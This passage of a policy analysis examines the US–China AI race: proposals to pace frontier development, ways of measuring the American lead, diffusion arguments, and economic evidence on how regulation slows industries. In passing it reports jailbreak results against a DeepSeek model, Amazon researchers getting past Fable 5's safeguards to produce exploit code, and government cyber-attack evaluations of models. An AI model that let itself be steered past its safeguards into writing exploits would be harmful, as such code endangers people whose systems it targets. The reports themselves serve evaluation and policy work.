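Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States could not. Under the square-root rule, the leading American laboratory would still work about 1.3 times as fast as two equal Chinese laboratories working together. Four Chinese laboratories together would have slightly more compute than the American one and work slightly faster. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* makes this objection, arguing that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory. It judged that China could match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, but noted that on current trends a single run would need millions by 2030.

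Parrack replies that the United States has enough compute to respond. He calculates that even if China put half its total compute into research, each frontier American laboratory could match that effort with a small part of its own. Pooling would also leave China with less compute for other uses. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) found that China can supply individual priority projects, but that its limited total compute restricts how many models it can train at once and how widely it can use them. So pooling is a serious threat to the American lead in research, but a much smaller threat to the American advantage in using AI.

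The argument is weaker if export controls fail. In Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an expert comments that controls are leaky and, on their own, will largely fail to hold back Chinese AI. If the American compute advantage fell by half at every level, the leading laboratory would work only about 1.3 times as fast as its rival. If the national compute ratio fell from nine to two, the Chinese laboratory would be faster, and the United States could no longer slow down without losing ground.

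Pacing is easier to reverse than a halt in building data centres, because a country that has only moved its chips to other work can move them back when its lead shrinks. Theft of a model is harder to deal with than a shrinking lead. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can close most of it by distilling or stealing models, and says that laboratories are not on track to keep out a hostile state. He sees pacing as a way to gain time to secure them. That favours slowing down early, when a stolen model would be less capable, but only if the companies spend the time on security.

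The United States might also lose its lead by mistake. Estimates of the lead differ by months, so a government that thought it had nine months and slowed down by five would fall behind if the true figure were three. The columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) thinks the loss could be permanent. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, he quotes Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, who says that a country could close a gap in missiles by building more of them, but might never catch up with an AI that keeps improving itself.

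Parrack estimates that, at equal ability, the American laboratory works 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese one. If China got ahead, its better models would speed up its research, but the Americans would still catch up as long as that speed-up was less than 1.9 times. If crossing some threshold doubled the pace of Chinese research, China would pull away slowly until the Americans crossed it too. A small mistake early on is therefore probably recoverable, but one made just before such a threshold might not be, which is a good reason to slow down by much less than the estimated lead.

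### Is pacing a gift to China?

Besides his objection about open models, Leavy argues that Amodei's plan threatens America's chance of reaching superintelligence first. This overlooks Amodei's limit on the slowdown, which is meant to keep American companies ahead. Thiessen's column attacks a nuclear-style freeze, which Amodei also opposes.

But pacing deliberately gives up part of the lead, which has other uses. If Bessent is right that China negotiates only because it is behind, the United States would have less leverage in talks after slowing down. Garekar reported that the administration rejects any slowdown. Amodei's supporters would have to show that the safety gained outweighs the leverage lost, and neither essay quantifies either.

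### Should a leading company set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf objects to the person proposing the plan. He believes Amodei is sincere but notes that Anthropic was winning the American race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks each part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company could revise any part that got in its way.

Karpf's most concrete criticism is of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. They would not be independent if Anthropic's funders paid them well, and if they earned a fifth of what the staff at the next desk earn, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen,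 the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed.

The second essay answers part of this, because it calls for a law and for an agency that could stop Anthropic's own training runs. An essay that OpenAI's leaders published the same day also called for limits, but according to Parekh it gave the government no role. Karpf's suspicion about motives still has some basis, because a limit on every company's progress tends to preserve their current order, which benefits whichever company is first. The waiting period is an exception, because it applies to significantly more capable models and so mainly restricts the leading company.

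### Does the plan assume the harm?

Amodei relies on the harm claim, that a Chinese lead would be dangerous in itself, but critics say he asserts this without demonstrating it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. Amodei warns that China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains, so a slightly better model does not by itself give a country military superiority.

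He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's argument, which warns that powerful AI could escape its makers but treats it as an obedient weapon when discussing China. This is not quite fair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects will risk losing control of their AI, and that they will be able to dominate democracies if they keep it.

His evidence for the first case is thin. Anthropic's May paper reports that only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. It also reports that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Those figures suggest that Chinese models are easier to misuse, but they are weak evidence of which country's laboratories are more likely to lose control of a model. The incidents that alarmed Amodei happened at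 American companies, and Shultz objects to his description of those companies as "carefully preventing" such risks.

Bauschard's last concern is that a large American lead could itself cause a war. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. If so, the export controls in Amodei's plan would widen the gap that frightens Beijing, while the visible American slowdown he also proposes would give Beijing less reason to act quickly.

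## How large the US lead is and what it is worth

A government that wants to slow its developers by less than the American lead has to know how long the lead is. Estimates published in 2026 ranged from a couple of weeks to about eight months. Much of the disagreement comes from how people measure the lead, and some comes from what they leave out.

### The US government's estimate

The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. On CAISI's tests, V4 was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results, from tests the company selected, suggested that V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier.

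CAISI uses a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 scored 800. To express the gap in months, CAISI compares when American and Chinese models reached the same level.

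| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Three school mathematics competitions | 96–100% | 96–97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research science) | 79% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
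| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |

V4 was at most seven points behind on six of the nine tests, and 33 to 39 points behind on the other three. Those three carry half the weight in V4's result, because CAISI weights five subject areas equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning have only one test each. CAISI developed two of the three tests. Outsiders can't check PortBench, because its tasks are secret. V4's hacking score is an estimate from a sample of the tasks. With a different choice of tests or weights, the gap could have been much smaller.

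CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which DeepSeek didn't have to do. Secret tasks also have an advantage, since developers can't train their models on them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Developers may be preparing these models for the public tests, or the private tests may happen to cover skills where the models are weaker. Either way, the private tests are probably the better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

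CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a smaller gap. The Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December overall, which puts it about six months behind. In hacking it matched one from February, a lag of about four months. But this evaluation left out the abstract puzzles, on which V4 had done badly, so the two overall figures are not fully comparable.

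### How a 3% gap can also be an eight-month gap

Other estimates make the lead look almost negligible. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March and called the gap "effectively closed". In October the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3%. These percentages are differences in scores, and a small difference can correspond to a lead of many months.

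Under CAISI's formula, the same lead in months can produce a large difference in success rates on one task and a small difference on another. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 multiplies the odds of success by about 14. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time, a difference of 43 percentage points. On an easier task that V4 solves 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.8% of the time, a difference of less than three points.

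Percentage gaps also shrink as models improve, even if the follower isn't catching up. Suppose the best models in both countries gain 460 points over the next eight months. On the task that V4 solved half the time, the new Chinese model succeeds 93% of the time and the new American one 99.5%. The gap has fallen from 43 percentage points to about six, but China is still eight months behind.

This may explain part of the decline in the gap that Bloomberg Intelligence reported. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives the gap as 9% in May and 6% in June, and it later fell to 3%. But Chinese companies also released several strong models in those months, so some of the decline is probably real.

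Stanford's percentages depend on where the rating scale starts, which is arbitrary. The 2025 edition of its index based them on Chatbot Arena, where users' votes give each model a rating like a chess player's. If the best American model has 1,500 points, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means that users prefer its answer to the best Chinese model's about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave that 56% unchanged but reduce the lead to 1.6%. Many users also ask questions that both models answer well, so their votes reveal little about which model is better at difficult research.

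### Averages, trends and Kimi K3

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many tests using a method like CAISI's, but it also estimates how well each test separates strong models from weak ones. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and finds how long it had been since the best American model was no better. Through about the end of 2025, this gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

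A daily average matters because the gap is smallest on the day a Chinese company releases a new model, and then grows as American companies release theirs. News coverage of a Chinese launch therefore tends to come when the gap is smallest.

For January to May 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with the closed frontier, which is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States. The average gap can be put at four, six or seven months, depending on the measure. It was four months if an open model counted as having caught up once there was at least a 5% chance that it was better, and six months if its estimated score had to be higher. The average gap in scores was eight points, or about seven months of progress, since Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year.

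Estimates differed even more for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on July 16. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American officials had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, whose headline put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated it in several ways:

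| Method | Gap |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Epoch index, nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Epoch index, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| Forecast time for China to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 8.6–11 months |

The two indexes disagree mainly because they test different things. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gives 58% of the weight in its index to short coding problems and tasks in which a model acts as an agent. Kimi K3 is good at these, but it did worse on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, than an American model that was seven months old. Its score on the Epoch index was also provisional, with a 90% range of about four points. At 14 points of progress a year, that range is equivalent to nearly four months, almost as large as the gap.

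The last row of the table estimates how long Chinese developers will need to match the best American model, while the other rows measure how long ago American models were as good as Kimi K3. The estimate in the last row is more useful to a legislator considering a halt, because it is closer to the time China would need to catch up if American developers stopped. Catching up could take longer than forecast if Chinese developers rely on copying new American models.

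### Models that no public test includes

Companies use their best models internally before they release them. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and selected partners got it on April 7. The public got Fable 5, which has a similar score, in June. Dating this level of ability from February instead of June adds three and a half months to the American lead.

That addition is probably too large. Chinese companies also test models before releasing them, so only the extra delay on the American side should count, and the February version may have been weaker than the one partners received. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing could account for about a month of the extra delay. The blogger also presumed in July that Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained successors, and suspected that legal uncertainty about releasing models with dangerous abilities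 was delaying their release.

A rule that delays releases can therefore make the lead look smaller without slowing American research. If the government spends 30 days examining a model that its developer is already using, public rankings will show China 30 days closer than it is.

Theft could also make these estimates wrong. A government that stole the weights of an unreleased American model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so it would not appear in any ranking. The public evidence can't rule out such a theft. A lead based on unreleased models lasts only as long as the companies can keep them secure.

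### Why ten times the compute buys only a few months

American developers have a much larger lead in computing power than these gaps suggest. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Scott Alexander estimated that a tenfold compute advantage is worth a lead of one to two years. Yet Zhipu, now called Z.ai, made GLM-5.2, which was only about six months behind in CAISI's results.

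Part of the explanation is that a single leading American laboratory has a smaller advantage, about 3.5-fold by Avi Parrack's estimate. By Alexander's conversion, that is worth 6.5 to 13 months, consistent with the measured gap. Better algorithms also let followers manage with less compute, and at the rates discussed earlier, a tenfold advantage might be worth ten months or less. But neither point fully explains the case of Z.ai, whose spending disadvantage was much larger than 3.5-fold.

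Estimates of Chinese compute may also miss chips that companies rent abroad or smuggle in. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power. If so, Moonshot depends heavily on chips outside China.

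Evidence that distillation helps Chinese developers has also grown. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training models on American output. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the release was delayed. One of The Business Times' sources attributed the delay partly to better American safeguards against distillation, and said new limits on overseas computing could push the release into 2027. This is one anonymous account of one model, but it is more direct evidence of distillation's role than the speed at which Chinese scores rise. Scores can also rise quickly because catching up is easier than discovering something new, or because developers train for well-known tests.

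Timing may also matter. A company that buys chips this year may not release a model trained on them until next year, so the models of 2026 partly reflect the smaller compute gap of earlier years. If this delay is a large part of the explanation, the American lead should soon widen.

The new restrictions could also widen the gap. If Moonshot releases a model every 12 months instead of every six, its newest model will be six months old on average instead of three. That adds three months to the average gap, even if each new model is as close to the frontier as before. If each release brings only as much progress as a six-month release does now, Moonshot will fall another six months behind every year.

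These explanations have different consequences for policy. American companies can lengthen their lead by blocking distillation, and the government can lengthen it by keeping Chinese companies from renting chips. Neither can do much to stop Chinese researchers from finding better algorithms.

### When a few months could be decisive

People who expect AI to cross a threshold, such as improving itself without human help, think a lead of a few months could settle the contest. How much a month matters depends on how fast AI is advancing. According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every four months, where length is the time a person would need. At that pace, an eight-month lead equals two doublings, so if American models can do 40-hour tasks, Chinese models can do 10-hour ones. If self-improvement shortened the doubling time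 to two months, the same lead would mean a sixteenfold difference in task length.

A joint evaluation of Kimi K3 by the British and American government testing bodies shows what such a gap can mean in practice (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The models were also tested on 41 security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, while the best American models achieved it for about 20 of the flaws.

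These results were preliminary and covered only hacking, and the simulated network had no defenders. They still support the view that a lead of a few months can make a large practical difference, but they also show that rivals may catch up quickly. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The best American models were still much more reliable, succeeding in six or seven attempts out of ten.

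A short lead can have lasting value if the leading country uses it to repair security flaws, as Representative Brian Mast suggested. An advantage in attack is more temporary, because it shrinks as the other side repairs its own flaws.

It is much less clear whether small leads grow by themselves. If better models already gave the leader a compounding advantage in research, its lead should be widening. On the Epoch index, scaling01 finds that Anthropic's scores have been rising by at least 18 points a year, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. On the Artificial Analysis index, though, Chinese models are improving faster and would overtake American ones in late 2027 if the trends continued. Kimi K3 was among the best models at writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run faster, so China may be closer to automating AI research than its overall scores suggest.

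### Jeffrey Ding and the case for adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that national power depends less on inventing a technology first than on using it widely. He studied the industrial revolutions, focusing on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which change how many industries work. Germany led the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more economically because it spread machine-based manufacturing across its economy. Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American firms put computers to wider use.

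Ding argues that widespread use of a technology requires many people with ordinary technical skills. In 1900 the United States had fewer leading scientists than Germany, but it trained many mechanical engineers. On this view, an American government worried about China should care at least as much about training people to use AI as about which lab has the best model.

The process has usually been slow. The economic historian Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electricity brought large productivity gains to American factories only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first central power stations opened. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around electric motors to get most of the benefit. If AI took as long, eight months would be less than 2% of the process.

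AI could spread much faster than that. Electricity could not redesign a factory, but a capable AI agent might help a firm reorganise its work, or do a job with little reorganisation. If so, the best model could bring economic gains within months, and Ding's historical cases would be a poor guide. Those cases are also about economic power over decades, so they don't rule out a sudden military advantage. The two views mainly disagree about whether people and institutions will need to adapt to AI, as they did to earlier technologies.

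### Which country uses AI more?

Adoption is even harder to compare than the models. The China Internet Network Information Center, a Chinese government agency, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. But Microsoft estimated that about 16% of working-age people in China used AI in the second half of that year, compared with 28% in the United States. Microsoft bases its estimates on usage data from its own products, adjusted for their market share, so they are weak evidence about China, where people mostly use Chinese services. Both sets of figures are also about a year old, and neither shows whether people use AI for serious work.

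China has a clear advantage in industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new installations there in 2024, against 34,000 in the United States. Most of these machines don't run on frontier models, but factories that already have robots and the engineers to maintain them may find it easier to add AI. Ding, however, argued in 2023 that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy.

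Chinese models are popular with developers around the world. China Daily reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, with about 85 trillion tokens in the 30 days to early October. But many customers of OpenAI and Anthropic buy directly from those companies, so OpenRouter's figures overstate the Chinese share of total use. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. It describes a feedback loop in which low prices and open models attract users, whose use helps improve the models and attract more users.

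Price is part of the appeal. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

Worldwide use of Chinese models differs from adoption in China. When a firm in Ohio builds a product on Qwen, Alibaba may gain influence and useful feedback, but the firm's higher productivity adds to American output. This is a loss if the race is measured by the success of American AI companies. On Ding's view it is at least partly a gain for the United States, so a ban on Chinese models could weaken the country by making AI more expensive for its firms.

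### Rules on developers and rules on users

Under the threshold view, a government has reason to worry mostly about rules that slow frontier research. Rules on how hospitals or employers use AI matter much less, although they can reduce the revenue that pays for the research. The diffusion view nearly reverses these priorities, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose AI raises output by 20% at firms that use it, half of all firms use it, and better models add four percentage points a year to the 20%. Delaying new models by six months would then lower output by two points at those firms and by one point nationally. A rule on users that cut the share of firms using AI from 50% to 45% would also lower national output by one point. A safety rule that raised training costs by 2% would delay new models by six days, on the upper estimate, and lower national output by a thirtieth of a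 point. The same loss would occur if one in 600 firms stopped using AI.

Some rules on users could increase adoption. A hospital may be more willing to buy an AI system if the law makes clear who pays when it makes a mistake. A supporter of Ding's view would mainly need to know whether such a rule makes organisations more or less likely to use AI.

The two views also differ on when a delay should apply. Suppose a rule makes a company wait 60 days before selling a new model but lets its researchers use it immediately. This hardly slows research, and it may even lengthen the lead, because competitors can't distil a model they don't have access to. But it makes every customer wait. Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period would instead slow the research that matters most on the threshold view, while letting firms use each new model as soon as it is ready.

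## How much rules and taxes slow an industry

Most estimates of how long a rule would delay AI developers come from people who support or oppose the rule. Economists have measured how rules and taxes affected other industries, usually by comparing firms that had to obey a rule with similar firms that didn't. These results are more reliable than guesses about AI laws, but none comes from an industry where a few companies are spending billions of dollars on a single technology.

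### Effects on innovation and new products

French labour law imposes extra duties on a firm when it reaches 50 employees, such as setting up a health and safety committee and a works council, which represents the staff and has a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used this threshold to study how regulation affects patenting. They followed 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007, all with 10 to 100 employees at the start. Larger firms were generally more likely to have patents, but the share with patents dropped sharply just below 50 employees. Some firms of that size seem to avoid innovations that would make them grow past the threshold.

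The drop could have had other causes, so the three economists also studied how 20,640 exporting manufacturers responded when foreign demand for their products rose. A French firm that already sold cars to China, for instance, benefited from the Chinese car boom without having caused it. On average, a 10% larger market raised a firm's patents by about 1.1%, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less.

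This comparison is credible because a firm with 48 employees is much like one with 52, apart from the duties. The estimate for the whole economy is less certain because it comes from a model that extends the result to firms far from the threshold. In that model, the duties act like a 2.6% tax on profits, reduce innovation by 5.7%, and lower annual economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

If an AI law made American progress 5.7% slower than China's, an eight-month lead would last nearly twelve years. The French figure could be too high or too low for frontier developers. The sample leaves out the largest French firms, and a company like OpenAI can't avoid a rule by staying small. But most of the estimated loss comes from firms above the threshold, which innovate a little less because growth is less profitable, and that could happen at an AI company too. However, the French firms lost only incremental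 patents, and the economists found no decline in heavily cited patents or those with unusually novel text. A race for the best model presumably depends more on advances of that kind.

Other studies of labour law have found different effects. Aghion and colleagues cite one that found more innovation in American states that made it harder to dismiss workers. Another, on multinational companies, found that strict dismissal laws reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation, the opposite of the French result. The 5.7% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for regulation in general.

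The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, seems at first to have had a much larger effect. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect in May 2018, and the number of new apps fell by 47%. The economists estimate that in the long run the law would reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third.

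This evidence is weaker than the French evidence. The GDPR covers any firm that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the firm is based, so there were few unaffected apps to compare with. The study therefore relies mostly on comparing the periods before and after the law took effect, and other things changed at the same time. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was removing outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. Its store lost 116,654 apps in one day, more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store was subject to the same law but had no comparable drop. It lost about 8% of its apps before the law took effect and about 10% in the following quarters.

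Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers, whose answers aren't affected by Google's clean-up. One in seven had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, so it may understate the law's effect. It suggests that the law did reduce the number of apps, but probably by much less than a third.

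Most app makers are tiny compared with frontier AI developers, and the GDPR may have helped some large companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15% after the law took effect, and that the market for those vendors became 17% more concentrated. Google's share grew relative to smaller vendors. A costly rule can hurt an industry's small firms and leave its leaders stronger. Harm to small firms matters less for the race with China, unless one of them would have become the next leader.

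### Moving to another state or another country

Taxes can also drive inventors away. *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues, 2021) combined a century of American patents with state and federal tax records. If a state's corporate tax rate rose from 20% to 21%, companies there would keep 79 cents of each dollar of profit instead of 80, or 1.25% less. The paper estimates that the state would then produce 1.6–3.5% fewer patents, while the average inventor working for a company would produce only about 0.6% fewer.

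The two results differ mainly because inventors move. If an inventor leaves New York for New Jersey, New York loses the patents but the country keeps them. *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*, a summary of the research published by Microeconomic Insights, reports that taxes affect individual inventors around half as much as they affect states. The figure for individuals is the better guide to the effect of a federal tax.

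The economists had good ways to rule out other explanations. For personal taxes, they compared inventors in the same state and year who were in different tax brackets, so a local recession could not explain the difference. They also isolated tax changes that came from federal law, which don't depend on any one state's economy. The results apply only loosely to AI, because most of these inventors did not need tens of thousands of chips to do their work.

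A national tax could drive some inventors out of the country. Earlier research that Akcigit and colleagues cite found that when top tax rates let top inventors keep 1% less of their income, the number of foreign ones living in a country fell by 1%, and the number of native ones by only 0.03%. American AI companies employ many researchers from abroad, so a heavy tax on their pay could do real damage. A tax on computing power or a safety rule would affect these researchers less directly, since it falls on their employer.

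Studies of environmental rules show a similar difference between local and national effects. Under the US Clean Air Act, polluting plants face stricter rules in counties with dirty air. Michael Greenstone's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002) used 1.75 million observations of factories to compare polluting plants in those counties with polluting plants elsewhere, allowing for changes that affected all of a county's factories, polluting or not. Over fifteen years, the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output in polluting industries, relative to the others. The national loss was smaller because some companies built their next plant in a cleaner county.

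Some production did go abroad. Rema Hanna, in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010), studied American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and found that the act raised regulated firms' foreign output by 9% and their foreign assets by 5.3%. She compared firms that the act affected to different degrees and allowed for trends in each industry.

*Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2022) looked for the same effect in Europe, using data on where 1,122 multinationals produced their emissions from 2007 to 2014. The 261 companies covered by the EU's carbon market did not shift emissions out of Europe. But carbon prices were low for much of that time and many factories got their permits free, so a higher price might have had more effect.

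Moving to the next county or state is much easier than moving abroad. A strict California law might therefore lead an AI company to build in Texas, which would be bad for California but wouldn't help China.

### When an AI company would leave

In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, Ostertag (2026) argues that a tax on computing power would drive investment out of the United States without slowing AI worldwide. She names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as places where companies want to build data centres, but doesn't estimate how high the tax would have to be to drive investment abroad. She works for the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes such taxes.

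How much a rule slows an industry depends largely on whether it applies where a company builds its models or where it sells them. A company can avoid a tax on chips in American data centres by putting its chips in Mexico. It can't avoid the GDPR that way, because the law protects people in the EU wherever the company is. The EU's AI Act similarly covers models sold in the EU but trained elsewhere. A company that dislikes such a rule can leave the market, but if the market is valuable it will usually comply and accept a lower profit. A rule on sales can also apply to foreign competitors. If the United States taxed AI services sold to Americans, a Chinese company selling them would owe the tax too, although collecting it on a downloaded model would be hard.

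The registration requirement in New York's RAISE Act applies to both building and selling, so a company that moved its laboratory to New Jersey would still have to register unless it also gave up its users in New York.

Even a tax on building may not push any of it abroad if the tax is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre costs $10 billion a year, and that running it abroad would cost an extra $300 million because of delays, security and greater political risk. A 2% tax would cost $200 million, so the company would stay and earn less, but a 5% tax would cost $500 million, so it would leave. It is therefore risky to assume that larger taxes won't move companies because small ones didn't.

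Data centre buildings and power connections are hard to move, even though the chips inside are easy to ship. A new tax would therefore mostly lower profits on existing data centres at first, and any relocation would appear later, when companies choose where to build new ones. Washington can also use export controls to limit how many advanced chips leave the country. Researchers can move, but they would want an employer with similar pay and enough chips. Most American customers would stay, so a company that left would still have a strong reason to sell to them.

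It also matters where companies move. If Anthropic trained a model in Mexico, the United States would lose construction jobs and tax revenue, but the model would still belong to an American company. China would gain only if something else happened as well, such as the model becoming easier to steal or the host country renting chips to Chinese developers. American export controls make it hard for an American developer to move to China and still get the best chips. So evidence that a tax drives data centres abroad doesn't by itself show that the tax would make the United States lose its lead.

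### What AI laws cost developers

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the supplier of a typical "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, would spend €6,000–7,000 on meeting the requirements and €3,000–7,500 on having compliance verified. Together, that is 5–9% of the price of a €170,000 system.

In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with Ostertag's think tank, predicted that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's estimates, replied that he had applied the act's costs for high-risk systems to all AI investment, and that many firms already met some of the requirements.

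Both estimates were forecasts made before legislators added duties for general-purpose models, so they are of little use for estimating the cost to frontier developers. But the dispute does show how much a total depends on which products a law covers. Similarly, California's privacy agency first estimated that its planned rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost about 52,000 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year, or about $67,000 each. It cut the estimate by nearly two-thirds after narrowing the rules.

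A frontier developer would hardly notice $67,000. Scott Alexander roughly estimates the cost of the state laws on frontier models at 1–2% of training costs, but his figure doesn't come from any company's accounts. Large developers have now had almost a year under California's SB 53, so those that think such laws are expensive could publish what this one has cost them.

### The interruptions of 2026

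In 2026, events interrupted the work of two leading American developers for much longer than a reporting rule would:

| Company | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access to its two most advanced models | 19 days from June 12 |
| OpenAI | Frontier training | About two weeks from late July |
| OpenAI | Frontier training and all use of its most capable models | Four to five weeks from late September |
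| OpenAI | The release of its latest model | Cancelled in late September |

Only Anthropic's interruption came from a government order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after their release. Its other models stayed available. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. When access returned on July 1, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described relations between the company and the administration as a "fragile truce".

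A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if it is right, the order would clearly fit the futility claim, because it kept foreigners from getting help that a Chinese company already offered.

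Some of the burden continued after July 1. Anthropic added a stricter filter that also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming and passes them to an older model. The company doesn't report how many customers left because of this. It also warned that new releases would essentially stop if the government held every developer to the same standard. That would be a far greater burden than an order against one company.

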